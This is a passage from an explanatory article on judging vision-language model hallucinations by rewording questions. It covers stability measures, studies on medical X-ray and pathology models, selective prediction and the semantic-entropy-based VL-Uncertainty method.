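Gemma-4-E4B peaked at 13.5% on the middle level. InternVL2.5-8B stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% throughout. The exact rates may be unreliable because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. InternVL2.5's average is 14.4% in a table but 3.4% in the text.

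The prompts about absent objects also differ in more than tone. The two most forceful levels include instructions to treat fragments and reflections as evidence and to choose "present" when in doubt. A model that follows these instructions will report more absent objects even if the forceful tone has no effect on it.

Even with those instructions, several models almost never answered that an absent object was present, although they often invented names and times. In the "present or absent" prompts, absence is one of the two answers. The other prompts, from the second level up, are requests for a name or a time, so the model has to work out that there is none.

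## Why should a small rewording expose an invented answer?

In the rewording test, a tester rephrases a question without changing its meaning and distrusts the answer if it changes. Overstating a count or demanding an answer changes the question itself, so neither counts as a rewording. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer or see the model's logits, so the test also works on commercial models.

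### The argument

The case for the test runs as follows:

1. Questions with the same meaning have the same correct answer. If a model says "yes" to one and "no" to another about the same image, at least one of the answers is wrong.
2. Clear visual evidence affects a model's answer much more than small differences in wording do.
3. So if a rewording changes the answer, the visual evidence was weak.
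4. Models invent objects and attributes mostly where the visual evidence is weak, so an answer that changes is more likely to be an invention.

Two contradictory answers to equivalent questions can't both be right. Testing a model with automatic rewordings assumes that the rewordings are equivalent, that visual evidence outweighs wording, and that invented answers are associated with weak evidence. Even if all three assumptions hold, a changed answer doesn't strictly prove that the evidence was weak.

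### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and +2.0 means odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of "yes". On this scale, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition:

$$\text{log-odds of "yes"} = \text{prior} + \text{visual evidence} + \text{wording effect}$$

An ideal model would have no wording effect. Suppose a real model has one, and that five rewordings of "Is there a chair in the image?" add −0.6, −0.4, −0.1, +0.2 and +0.5. The same five sentence patterns have the same effects when used to ask about a fork. The model answers "yes" whenever the total is above zero.

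| Object | Prior | Visual evidence | Sum | Log-odds with the five rewordings | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent chair | +2.0 | −1.7 | +0.3 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.2, +0.5, +0.8 | 2 no, 3 yes |
| Small fork, present | −0.5 | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.2, +0.5, +0.8 | 2 no, 3 yes |
| Absent chair, stronger prior | +4.0 | −1.7 | +2.3 | +1.7, +1.9, +2.2, +2.5, +2.8 | 5 yes |

The absent chair and the real fork have the same small margin, 0.3, before the wording has any effect. They also get identical answers, so no score computed from those answers could tell them apart. Instability therefore shows that the margin is small, but not whether the answer is false.

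The margin can also be small when the evidence is relatively strong. The evidence about the chair is twice as strong as the evidence about the fork and points to the right answer, but the prior nearly cancels it, so the answer is unstable. With a prior of zero, the same evidence would give five correct noes.

With a prior of +4.0, all five answers are "yes" and all are wrong. The test misses stable errors like this one, which is similar to models reporting four legs on a five-legged dog.

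### What agreement between rewordings measures

Researchers can measure real margins in open models. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) defines the margin of a yes/no answer as

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

with both probabilities taken at the first word of the answer, and computes it for intact images, for altered ones and with no image at all. The margin without an image is a rough measure of the prior in the worked example, and the change when the image is added is a rough measure of the visual evidence.

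There is some direct evidence that unstable answers have small margins, but it comes from text-only models. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to French inputs and found that the answers that went from correct to wrong were concentrated among those with small original margins.

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, worked out what the share of agreeing answers should be, also for text-only models. Let $m$ be the log-odds of "yes" for an average wording, and let each rewording add a random amount $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean 0 and scale 1, the share of rewordings that get a "yes" is

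$$P(m + \varepsilon > 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The right-hand side also converts log-odds of $m$ into a probability. So by asking the question in many wordings and counting the answers, a user can recover the probability that the model gives to "yes", even if the provider doesn't reveal it. The share of "yes" answers is 57% for a margin of 0.3 and 91% for a margin of 2.3.

This is the model's confidence in its answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong, as with the second chair. The share also depends on how strongly wording affects the model. If the random amounts are half as large, $m$ is replaced by $2m$ in the formula, and the share for a margin of 2.3 rises from 91% to 99%. A model that wording hardly affects will therefore appear nearly certain of almost every answer.

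Yang and colleagues tested the method on three language models and three sets of multiple-choice science questions, with ten rewordings per question. In all nine combinations, agreement across rewordings separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the model's own probabilities did. For Mistral-7B on the ARC-Challenge questions, the AUROC was 84.7% with rewordings and 74.1% with probabilities. But the comparison uses the best of four ways of rewording for each combination, which favours the method. The method also takes the most common answer over the rewordings as the model's answer, which lowered Mistral's accuracy from 74.2% to 60.2%.

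A correct answer can also be unstable. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learned to reword questions, without changing their meaning, so that language models fail. GPT-5 correctly answered 645 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 14.6% of them, at least one of five rewordings that a judging model accepted as equivalent then led it to a wrong answer. The program looked for such failures, so ordinary rewordings would probably cause fewer. But rejecting every answer that changes would mean rejecting these correct answers too.

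### Does visual evidence outweigh wording?

If visual evidence keeps answers stable, removing the image should make them less stable. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested this in *PSF-Med* with medical VLMs that answer questions about chest X-rays. They asked whether a finding was present, reworded the question, and counted how often at least one rewording changed the answer. They then repeated this with a blank image in place of the X-ray.

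| Model | Answer changed, real X-ray | Answer changed, blank image | Same answer with X-ray and blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 44.3% | 66.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.2% | 85.0% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 29.3% | 71.2% |

MedGemma-4B's results are consistent with the argument, since its answers change more than twice as often without an X-ray. CheXagent's answers are about equally unstable with or without one. The paper gives different base rates for the same model in different tables, so the smaller differences may mean little.

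MedGemma-27B is the most stable of the three, but it also gives the same answer 85% of the time without the X-ray. Much of its stability may therefore come from its prior, as with the second chair, so a low rate of change doesn't prove that a model uses the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the model's attention on 200 X-rays where radiologists had marked the finding. When a rewording changed the answer, the model had given the marked area 41% less attention than when the answer stayed the same. This is consistent with unstable answers resting on weak evidence, although attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses.

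The same paper casts doubt on the assumption that wording effects are small. The researchers found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) in MedGemma-4B that is strong for formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and weak for casual ones ("Does this show a big heart?"). In 158 pairs of questions to which the model had given contradictory answers, they removed the feature's share of the difference between the two wordings. This moved the margin between "yes" and "no" by 1.31 logits on average, undoing about 45% of the rewording's effect. The whole effect was therefore probably close to three logits, which is several times the largest effect in the worked example and enough to overturn fairly clear evidence.

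These 158 pairs are extreme cases, because the researchers chose them for having answers that changed. On 158 pairs with consistent answers, the same intervention moved the margin by only 0.03 logits. The feature also suggests that wording effects are not random. According to Sadanandan and Behzadan, formal wording makes the model more inclined to say "no" and casual wording more inclined to say "yes". Five formal rewordings would then all push the answer in the same direction, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. A good set of rewordings should vary in tone as well as in vocabulary.

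Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Shaking to Reveal*, start from nearly the opposite assumption, again for text-only models. They add a sentence after the model's answer that changes the tone but not the content, and measure how far the model's internal vectors move. They expect the vectors to move further for true answers than for invented ones. They reason that a true answer rests on specific evidence in the input, which the extra sentence can obscure, while an invented answer has little such evidence to obscure.

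The two views are partly compatible, because a large shift inside the model doesn't have to change the answer. If the log-odds of "yes" fall from +5 to +3, the model still answers "yes", whereas a fall from +0.3 to −0.1 changes the answer to "no". Luo and colleagues also train their detector to enlarge the movement for true answers and reduce it for invented ones, so its success doesn't show that an unmodified model behaves this way. Still, their result is a reason not to treat "true answers move less" as a general law.

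### Do the rewordings mean the same?

A model should sometimes give different answers to questions that differ in meaning. In a kitchen with a stool but no chair, the correct answer to "Is there a chair?" is no, and the correct answer to "Is there anything to sit on?" is yes. A tester who treats the two questions as equivalent will mistake these correct answers for a sign of hallucination.

Automatic rewording often changes a question's meaning. Yu and colleagues had several language models reword questions from TruthfulQA, then used DeepSeek-V3 to check whether the meaning had stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3 judged that only 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's rewordings kept the meaning, compared with 98% of Qwen3-4B's. But many of Qwen3-4B's rewordings were nearly copies of the original, which hardly test whether wording matters. A tester therefore has to balance the risk of changing the meaning against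 the risk of barely changing the wording.

Rewordings that pass a check can still be faulty. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a language model to confirm that each rewording would have the same answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. Yet their examples pair "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung" and "atelectasis" with "lung collapse". Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, and atelectasis is lung tissue that has lost its air, so nearly the same phrase describes two different conditions. A model that changes its answer between "atelectasis" and "lung collapse" may just be treating "lung collapse" as pneumothorax.

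Adding detail to a question is also risky. One question in *Just rephrase it!* is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct answer is saliva. The longest rewording adds that the change happens through "enzyme secretion", which makes the two wrong options that mention enzymes more attractive.

### From human rewordings to generated questions

Researchers were testing image questions in several wordings before today's VLMs existed. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) took 40,504 questions, each about a different photograph. They showed annotators each question with its correct answer and asked for three rewordings that kept the same answer. Annotators then compared each rewording with the original and rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings, or about 1%, for a different meaning or bad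 grammar. People rewrote the rejected ones.

Each question now had four wordings. To score a model, Shah and colleagues took every possible group of $k$ wordings and counted the groups in which all the answers were right:

$$\text{CS}(k) = \frac{\text{groups of } k \text{ wordings with only correct answers}}{\text{all groups of } k \text{ wordings}}$$

If a model answers three of the four wordings correctly, this consensus score is 3/4 for single wordings, 3/6 for pairs, 1/4 for groups of three and 0 for all four. Pythia, a model whose ensemble version had won the 2018 visual question answering competition, had an average consensus score of 39.5% for all four wordings, compared with 54.2% accuracy on the individual rewordings.

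The consensus score requires an answer key, and it scores four identical wrong answers the same as four different wrong answers. It measures how reliable a model is on a test set, but a user can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, used rewording as a warning that an answer may be wrong. They argued that if a model's answer depends on how a question is worded, the model has probably not understood the question well and is more likely to be wrong. They also drew on earlier work that slightly changes a model's internal vectors and checks whether the output changes. Users of a commercial model can't change those vectors directly, but they can reword the question instead, which should produce vectors close to the original ones.

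Their algorithm uses two models, the one under test and a smaller one that writes questions:

1. Ask the model under test the original question about the image, and record its answer $a_0$.
2. Give the image and $a_0$ to the question writer, and have it write a question to which $a_0$ would be the answer.
3. Ask the model under test this new question about the same image.
4. Repeat the last two steps $k$ times. The consistency score is the share of new questions that get the answer $a_0$.

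If four of the five new questions get matching answers, the score is 4/5. Khan and Fu trained their question writer on ordinary question-answer pairs about photographs.

Many of the generated questions are not rewordings, because the question writer is not given the original question. For a question about what type of food the people were eating, with the answer "big sandwich", it wrote "why are the people hungry?". For the answer "scissors", one generated question was what the scissors were being used for. Khan and Fu call these questions pseudo-rephrasings and argue that a generated question only needs to have the same correct answer as the original, but these two examples don't meet that requirement.

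Earlier results suggest that bad questions can do harm. Shah and colleagues also trained a model to generate questions, to give their answering models more practice with varied wordings. Training on all the generated questions lowered Pythia's accuracy on a standard test from 68.6% to 63.8%. When they kept only questions that resembled the original or that the model answered correctly, accuracy rose to 68.9%. Khan and Fu's algorithm doesn't filter its questions this way.

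A false first answer can also carry over into the reworded questions. When Khan and Fu gave their question generator a photograph of surfers with the answer "unicorns", it produced "what animals are in the water?" and "what animals are painted on the surfboard?". Both questions presuppose animals that aren't there. A model that accepts this premise will name an animal, and if it repeats the first answer, that invented answer will get a higher consistency score.

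The model may instead name something different each time, and the method then catches the error for a reason that has little to do with wording. If the first answer is "bicycle", the question writer can easily ask about a bicycle that is in the picture, but if there isn't one, its questions will fit the picture badly and the answers may vary. The method would then be checking whether the picture supports the answer. Some of its questions are also duplicates ("how many roses are in the vase?" appears twice in one set of five), and BLIP, one of the models tested, always answers the same question the same way. Five matching answers can therefore amount to fewer than five checks. Later methods such as VL-Uncertainty reword the original question.

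### Risk and coverage

To judge a warning signal, researchers let the model decline to answer when the signal looks bad. This is known as selective prediction, an idea that *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces back to work by Chow in 1957. If $s$ is the signal and the model answers only when $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, then

$$\text{coverage} = P(s \geq \tau), \qquad \text{risk} = P(\text{wrong} \mid s \geq \tau)$$

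Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the error rate on those questions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 9 wrong has 60% coverage and 15% risk. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both. If the signal is useless, risk stays the same however many questions the model declines. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) applies the same definitions to individual claims in a longer answer, so a VLM can leave out one doubtful object and keep the rest of its description.

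Khan and Fu tested BLIP and other models, all of which are now old. BLIP has about 200 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the usual version of LLaVA-1.5. BLIP gets about 52% of answers wrong on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. Khan and Fu grouped the original questions by how many of the five questions generated for each had received the same answer as the original. Within each group, they then had BLIP decline the questions it was least confident about until its error rate on the rest fell to a chosen level.

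At a risk of 20%, coverage was 0.25 for all questions and 0.44 for those where all five answers agreed. These figures can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. Only about 40% of the OK-VQA questions had five agreeing answers, yet coverage in that group reaches 1.0 once the permitted risk is high enough, so Khan and Fu must be counting coverage within the group. As a share of the whole test set, the 0.44 is about 0.18 (0.44 × 0.40).

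The same conversion is possible for the other groups, because the paper reports that the remaining questions were spread roughly evenly over the lower levels of agreement:

| Agreeing answers required | Approximate share of questions kept | Coverage within that share | Coverage of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At least 1 | 88% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| At least 2 | 76% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
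| At least 3 | 64% | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| At least 4 | 52% | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| All 5 | 40% | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Requiring agreement in addition to BLIP's own confidence therefore gained almost nothing, and requiring full agreement reduced the number of questions BLIP could answer at this level of risk.

Agreement alone carries some information. If BLIP answers only when all five answers agree, it answers about 40% of the questions and gets between 40% and 45% of those wrong, which is better than 52%. BLIP's confidence is a better guide, since the 40% of answers in which it is most confident have an error rate of about 30%. Consistency and confidence rank the questions differently, as Khan and Fu point out, but consistency ranks them less well on this test. Consistency is mainly useful when a provider hides the model's confidence.

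Agreement helped even less on AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make models fail. At a risk of 40%, BLIP's coverage was 0.51 for all questions and 0.53 for the group with five agreeing answers, which contained about a sixth of the questions. At a risk of 30%, coverage was lower in that group than overall (0.04 against 0.09). Users would have needed another signal most on these questions, because BLIP's confidence was also a poor guide. Even among the 10% of answers in which it was most confident, 31% were wrong.

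A related test gives mixed results on newer models. *SIEVES* (2026) asks the same question five times with random sampling, without rewording it, and scores each answer by how often it recurs. For OpenAI's o3, this worked particularly well on V* Bench, a test of small details in large photographs, where o3 is usually right and usually repeats the same answer. For Pixel-Reasoner, coverage (the share of questions answered) was zero at every strict limit on the error rate. This is probably because the score can't exceed five out of five, so if too many unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold is strict enough and the model has to decline every question.

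## How often do answers change when only the wording does?

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reworded multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tumours, and 8% to 23% of the answers changed. Accuracy did not measurably change in any of the four models they tested, so someone who saw only the accuracy scores might conclude that wording makes no difference.

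### How equal gains and losses hide the changes

A rewording can turn a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. If both happen equally often, accuracy stays the same. In this made-up example, a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions in two wordings:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 7 | 23 | 30 |
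| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but at least 14 answers have changed. If four of the 23 answers that stayed wrong also switched to a different wrong option, the total is 18.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a paper on text-only models, therefore reports losses and gains separately, each as a share of the answers that could have changed that way. In the example, the model loses 7 of its 70 right answers (10%) and corrects 7 of its 30 wrong ones (23%).

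This difference makes the rewording test useful. When the answer to a yes/no question changes, it goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If both happen equally often, half of the original answers that changed were wrong. For a model that is right 90% of the time, only 10% of all answers are wrong, so an answer that changes is five times as likely to be wrong as an average one. For a model that is right half the time, an answer that changes is no more likely to be wrong than any other.

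The pathology results are harder to interpret. One of the four models, Qwen3, takes only text, so it never received the slides. SlideChat, a VLM built for pathology slides, was the most stable, but on 1,227 questions from the same benchmark it got 74.8% right with the slide and 74.4% without it. Similar accuracy could hide changed answers here too, but it doesn't suggest that the slide helps. Some of the changes therefore probably have little to do with how well a model processes images.

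Zhang and colleagues also varied the text around the question, either by rewriting a framing sentence or by adding a line that gave the model a role. SlideChat changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied. Adding the role line significantly shifted Qwen3-VL's accuracy.

### Counting questions or counting rewordings

Suppose a tester rewords a question four times and one rewording changes the answer. As *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the rate of changed answers is 100% if the tester asks whether any rewording changed the answer, and 25% if the tester counts each rewording separately.

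The share of questions with at least one changed answer can be much higher than the share of answers that each rewording changes. If each of four rewordings changes 10% of the answers, between 10% and 40% of questions have at least one change, depending on how often the changes fall on the same questions. If the changes are independent, the share is $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$. Adding more rewordings can raise this share but not lower it, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean the model is less stable.

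The chest X-ray study by Sadanandan and Behzadan is much larger than the pathology study, with 26,850 questions and 92,856 rewordings, or about 3.5 per question. GPT-5-mini checked each rewording for equivalence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same judgement on 458 of 500 pairs. On X-rays from a Boston hospital, the share of rewordings that changed the answer ranged from 3.3% for a fine-tuned version of MedGemma-4B to 36.8% for RadFM, an older medical model. For the ordinary MedGemma-4B, it was 6.7%. That set has 2.7 rewordings per question, so up to 18% of questions could be affected. The paper reports a rate of 18.2% for the same model elsewhere, and counting by question instead of by rewording may explain much of the gap between that and 6.7%.

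GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%, but these figures can't be compared with the others because both models were tested on the 500 questions that had caused the most changes across models.

The kind of rewording mattered more than most differences between models. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of the answers, and restructuring the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Rewordings such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or "Can X be identified?" changed the most answers, 25% to 35%.

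Sadanandan and Behzadan treat these last rewordings as equivalent, but that is debatable. A faint shadow may suggest pneumonia in a patient who doesn't have it, and a patient can have a disease that can't be identified on the X-ray. Some of the changed answers may therefore be reasonable responses to a slightly different question.

### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

A model that ignored the question would never change its answer, so a tester also needs edits that should change the answer. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reformulations, which keep the expected answer, from semantic changes, which alter it. It tested 22 open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on seven collections of multiple-choice questions. In six of the collections, the model compares two images shown side by side to answer questions such as "Which animal has longer fur?"

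Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, wrote three reformulations and up to three semantic changes of each question. The researchers checked the semantic changes by hand. They then measured how often the tested model's answer correctly stayed the same after a reformulation and changed after a semantic change.

The supplement to *PARC* gives the results on a calibrated scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.63 therefore doesn't mean that 63% of answers matched. With two options, chance is 50%, so a calibrated score $c$ corresponds to a raw share of $0.5 + 0.5c$. Converting the scores for the six two-image collections and averaging them gives:

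| Change to the question | Example | Should the answer change? | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made into an instruction | State which animal has longer fur. | No | 12% |
| Shortened | Which fur is longer? | No | 14% |
| Lengthened | In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? | No | 20% |
| "Not" added | Which animal has not longer fur? | Yes | 70% |
| "More" changed to "less" | Which animal has less long fur? | Yes | 62% |
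| Opposite word used | Which animal has shorter fur? | Yes | 57% |

The reformulations lowered average accuracy by only two to four points, so here too most of the changes in answers don't show up in accuracy. Lengthening the question changed about as many answers as brightening the images did.

The models did worse on the semantic changes. When the question asked for the opposite, they kept their old answer 30% to 43% of the time. Some of the stability under reformulation may therefore arise because parts of the question have little effect on the answer. Another possibility is that the models distinguish "longer" from "shorter" but tend to answer "left" either way.

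Larger models within a family were generally more consistent. InternVL2-40B did best over all the variations, including changes to the images.

### The effect of one added word

Earlier evidence comes from Dumpala and colleagues, whose GPT-4o results on mismatched captions used SugarCrepe++. This is a set of 4,757 examples, each with a photograph, two correct captions in different words and one wrong caption. They also tested BakLLaVA, an open model similar to LLaVA, with five versions of the instruction to find the wrong caption. Two of them differ by a single word, "Which of the three captions does not correspond to the image?" and "Which one of the three captions does not correspond to the image?". These are BakLLaVA's accuracies with each:

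| Position of the wrong caption | Swapped objects, "which" | Swapped objects, "which one" | Replaced objects, "which" | Replaced objects, "which one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31.7% | 47.5% | 47.6% | 30.3% |
| Second | 26.2% | 51.3% | 45.3% | 42.6% |
| Third | 64.1% | 75.1% | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The study reports accuracy, not the share of answers that changed, but the difference in accuracy sets a minimum for that share. When accuracy rises from 26.2% to 51.3%, at least a quarter of the answers must have changed. The true share could be much higher, because some correct answers may have become wrong and offset part of the gain.

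The position of the wrong caption often mattered more than the wording. With most of the instructions, BakLLaVA did best when the wrong caption came third, probably because it tended to answer "(3)".

GPT-4o was steadier. Its accuracy differed by one to nine points between two equivalent instructions, depending on the type of caption and the order. Changing the answer options affected it much more. When the researchers removed "none", its average accuracy on swapped objects rose from about 48% to 68%.

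Several newer studies cover similar ground, although none of them repeats this test on newer models that answer questions:

- *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision–Language Models* (2025) tested nine image-text encoders, which score how well a caption fits an image, on 40,000 MSCOCO photographs. Encoders from the SigLIP family sometimes gave captions with a wrong object or colour a higher score than captions written by people.
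- Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan tested models that answer multiple-choice questions in *Promptception* (2025). Small changes to the phrasing and structure of the prompt moved accuracy by up to 15% for some prompts and models, and commercial models were more sensitive to phrasing than open ones.
- Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, tested newer open models on HallusionBench, a benchmark of visual illusions and misleading images, with five rewordings of each question. After standard reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.8% on the original questions and 62.2% on average over the rewordings. The standard deviation across rewordings was 2.8 points.

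Kang and colleagues reduced that standard deviation to 0.8 points with a different training method. The method still rewards only the final answer, but it credits each reasoning step based on where the model returns to the image. Accuracy can vary little even when many answers change.

### What makes a rewording fair?

A fair rewording must keep the correct answer the same for every image, not just the one being tested. It must also keep the same assumptions, possible answers, and answer format.

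"Does the image show a chair?" is a good rewording of "Is there a chair in the image?", but "Can you see the chair in the image?" is not. Although it is also a yes/no question with the same correct answer, the word "the" presupposes a chair, so a model that changes its answer from "no" to "yes" may have accepted a false premise.

Published rewordings break these rules fairly often. Another of BakLLaVA's five instructions is "Do any of these captions fail to correspond with the image?", which drops the assumption that one of them is wrong. GPT-4o improved when the "none" option was removed, which shows how much the answer format matters. Changing the order of the options while rewording the question would also make it impossible to tell which change affected the answer.

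A language model can change a question's meaning even when told to preserve it. Kang and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep each question's intent and answer while making the words as different as possible. They reviewed a fifth of the rewordings by hand and rejected about 8%, because the answer had changed or the question had become ambiguous. GPT-4 wrote replacements for the rejected ones. The rejection rate was about 1% for the rewordings that people wrote for Shah and colleagues in 2019, though their annotators had an easier instruction to follow.

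An error rate of 8% matters more when a tester uses several rewordings per question. With five unchecked rewordings and independent errors, $1 - 0.92^5 \approx 34\%$ of the questions would have at least one faulty rewording. If a question counts as unstable after a single changed answer, faulty rewordings could then account for a good part of the measured instability. Zhang and colleagues describe their rewordings as semantically equivalent, but they don't explain in their methods section how they checked this or how many they used per question.

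### Repeating the identical prompt

Many VLMs choose each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can get different answers. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 each time, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. A tester who rewords the question once and sees 18% of such answers change has therefore found no effect of wording.

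The remedy is to repeat each prompt without changing it and compare the rates. Let $p_1$ be the probability of "yes" with the original wording and $p_2$ the probability with the rewording. One answer to each will disagree with probability

$$D = p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$$

Two answers to the same wording will disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ or $2p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the average of these two from $D$ leaves

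$$D - \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big] = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

which is zero only if the wording makes no difference. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.7$, the two wordings disagree 34% of the time. Repeating the original alone gives 18%, which would suggest that wording accounts for the other 16 points. But the rewording disagrees with itself 42% of the time, so the average for repeated prompts is 30%, and only four points remain. The tester therefore needs to repeat the rewording as well as the original.

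Greedy decoding avoids random variation from sampling. Sadanandan and Behzadan used it for the open models and deterministic settings for the commercial ones, so sampling should explain few if any of the answer changes they found. Zhang and colleagues' methods section reports neither their sampling settings nor a repeated-prompt control, so some of their 8% to 23% could be random variation.

Repeating the same prompt can't replace rewording it, either. CheXOne, a chest X-ray model, has a high published score for self-consistency, which measures agreement between repeated samples. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, it still changed between 10.3% and 14.7% of its answers per rewording, depending on the hospital.

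### When a model denies what its caption described

A model's outputs can also contradict each other when the task changes. Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe an image of a living room in detail. The caption included a dining table and a potted plant that weren't there. When they then asked "Is there a dining table in the image?" and the same question about the plant, the model answered "no" both times.

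A caption prompt and a direct question ask for different things, so a disagreement between their answers is not a rewording effect. The caption prompt lets the model choose what to mention, while the direct question names the object and needs only a yes or no. A disagreement still shows that one of the answers is wrong.

To find out, Han and colleagues turned the claims in captions into yes/no questions and checked 100 of the answers by hand for each of two models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are the shares of answers that were correct:

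| Claim | "No" answers that were correct | "Yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Object is present | 94% | 97% |
| Attribute | 80% | 82% |
| Relation | 77% | 74% |

A "no" about an object is therefore good evidence that the caption invented it, but a "no" about a colour or number is less reliable. The percentages are imprecise because the 100 questions fall into six groups, with an average of about 17 in each.

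Direct questions can still miss many invented objects, despite the 97% figure. On AMBER, a benchmark that asks about absent objects, the same model correctly answered "no" only 71.5% of the time. Suppose a set of captions mentions 100 objects, ten of them invented. If the model confirms all 90 real objects and wrongly confirms 28.5% of the invented ones, it gives about 93 yeses, of which about three are wrong, so 97% of its yeses are correct.

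## How is a stability score computed from reworded questions?

When every answer is "yes" or "no", a tester can measure stability by counting how many answers match. Free-form answers are harder to compare, because "a chair" and "there's a chair next to it" differ in wording but not in meaning. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) presents a method meant for both kinds of answer. It rewords the question, blurs the image, groups the answers by meaning and computes a single number from the groups.

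### Semantic entropy

That number is the semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed for text-only models. They put the same question to a model ten times, without rewording it, and let random sampling vary the answers. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either one is true, the other must be true as well. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

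$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. The standard version estimates $p(c)$, the probability that an answer falls in meaning group $c$, from the probabilities the model gave to its answers. When these probabilities aren't available, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version in which $p(c)$ is the share of answers in the group, and they found it works about as well.

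Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 79.0%. Entropy computed on the exact wordings of the answers, without grouping them by meaning, reached 69.1%. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model that learned a false fact in training will repeat it every time, so its entropy will be zero.

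Grouping can also separate compatible answers. In one example, a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in another. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### The steps of VL-Uncertainty

VL-Uncertainty works as follows:

1. Ask the VLM the original question about the original image, with almost no randomness. This is the answer to be judged.
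2. Have a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reword the question five times. Its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the later rewordings tend to stray further from the original.
3. Make five blurred copies of the image, with a blur radius that rises from 0.6 to 1.4.
4. Pair the mildest rewording with the mildest blur, and so on up to the strongest of each. Ask the VLM all five pairs, with random sampling switched on.
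5. Have Qwen2.5 sort the five answers into groups by mutual entailment.
6. Compute the entropy over the groups. If it is above 1, flag the original answer as a hallucination.

Steps 5 and 6 come from semantic entropy, apart from the fixed threshold. The new parts are the rewording, the blur and the matched pairing. Zhang and colleagues explain the blur by comparing the VLM to a short-sighted person. If that person names the same object with and without glasses, they are probably sure what it is.

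The score doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the rewording, the blur or random sampling can each change an answer. The method also doesn't check whether a rewording keeps the same correct answer and the same assumptions. Zhang and colleagues treat blur as preserving the meaning of the image, which is reasonable for a table but less so for a fork a few pixels wide.

Suppose the question about the kitchen is "What is beside the table?", and the correct answer is the cat. The five altered prompts produce "a chair", "there's a chair beside it", "a chair", "a cat" and "a stool". That makes one group of three and two groups of one, so the entropy is

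$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

The entropy is just below 1, so the method accepts the original answer, even if that answer was "a chair". If one of the three had been "a wooden chair", it would have formed its own group, since a chair need not be wooden. That one adjective would have raised the entropy to 1.33, and the method would have flagged the answer.

The entropy is computed only from the five answers to the reworded questions, not from the original answer. If the model answered "a dishwasher" to the original question and "a cat" to all five rewordings, the score would be zero and "a dishwasher" would pass as stable.

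### What a threshold of 1 can flag

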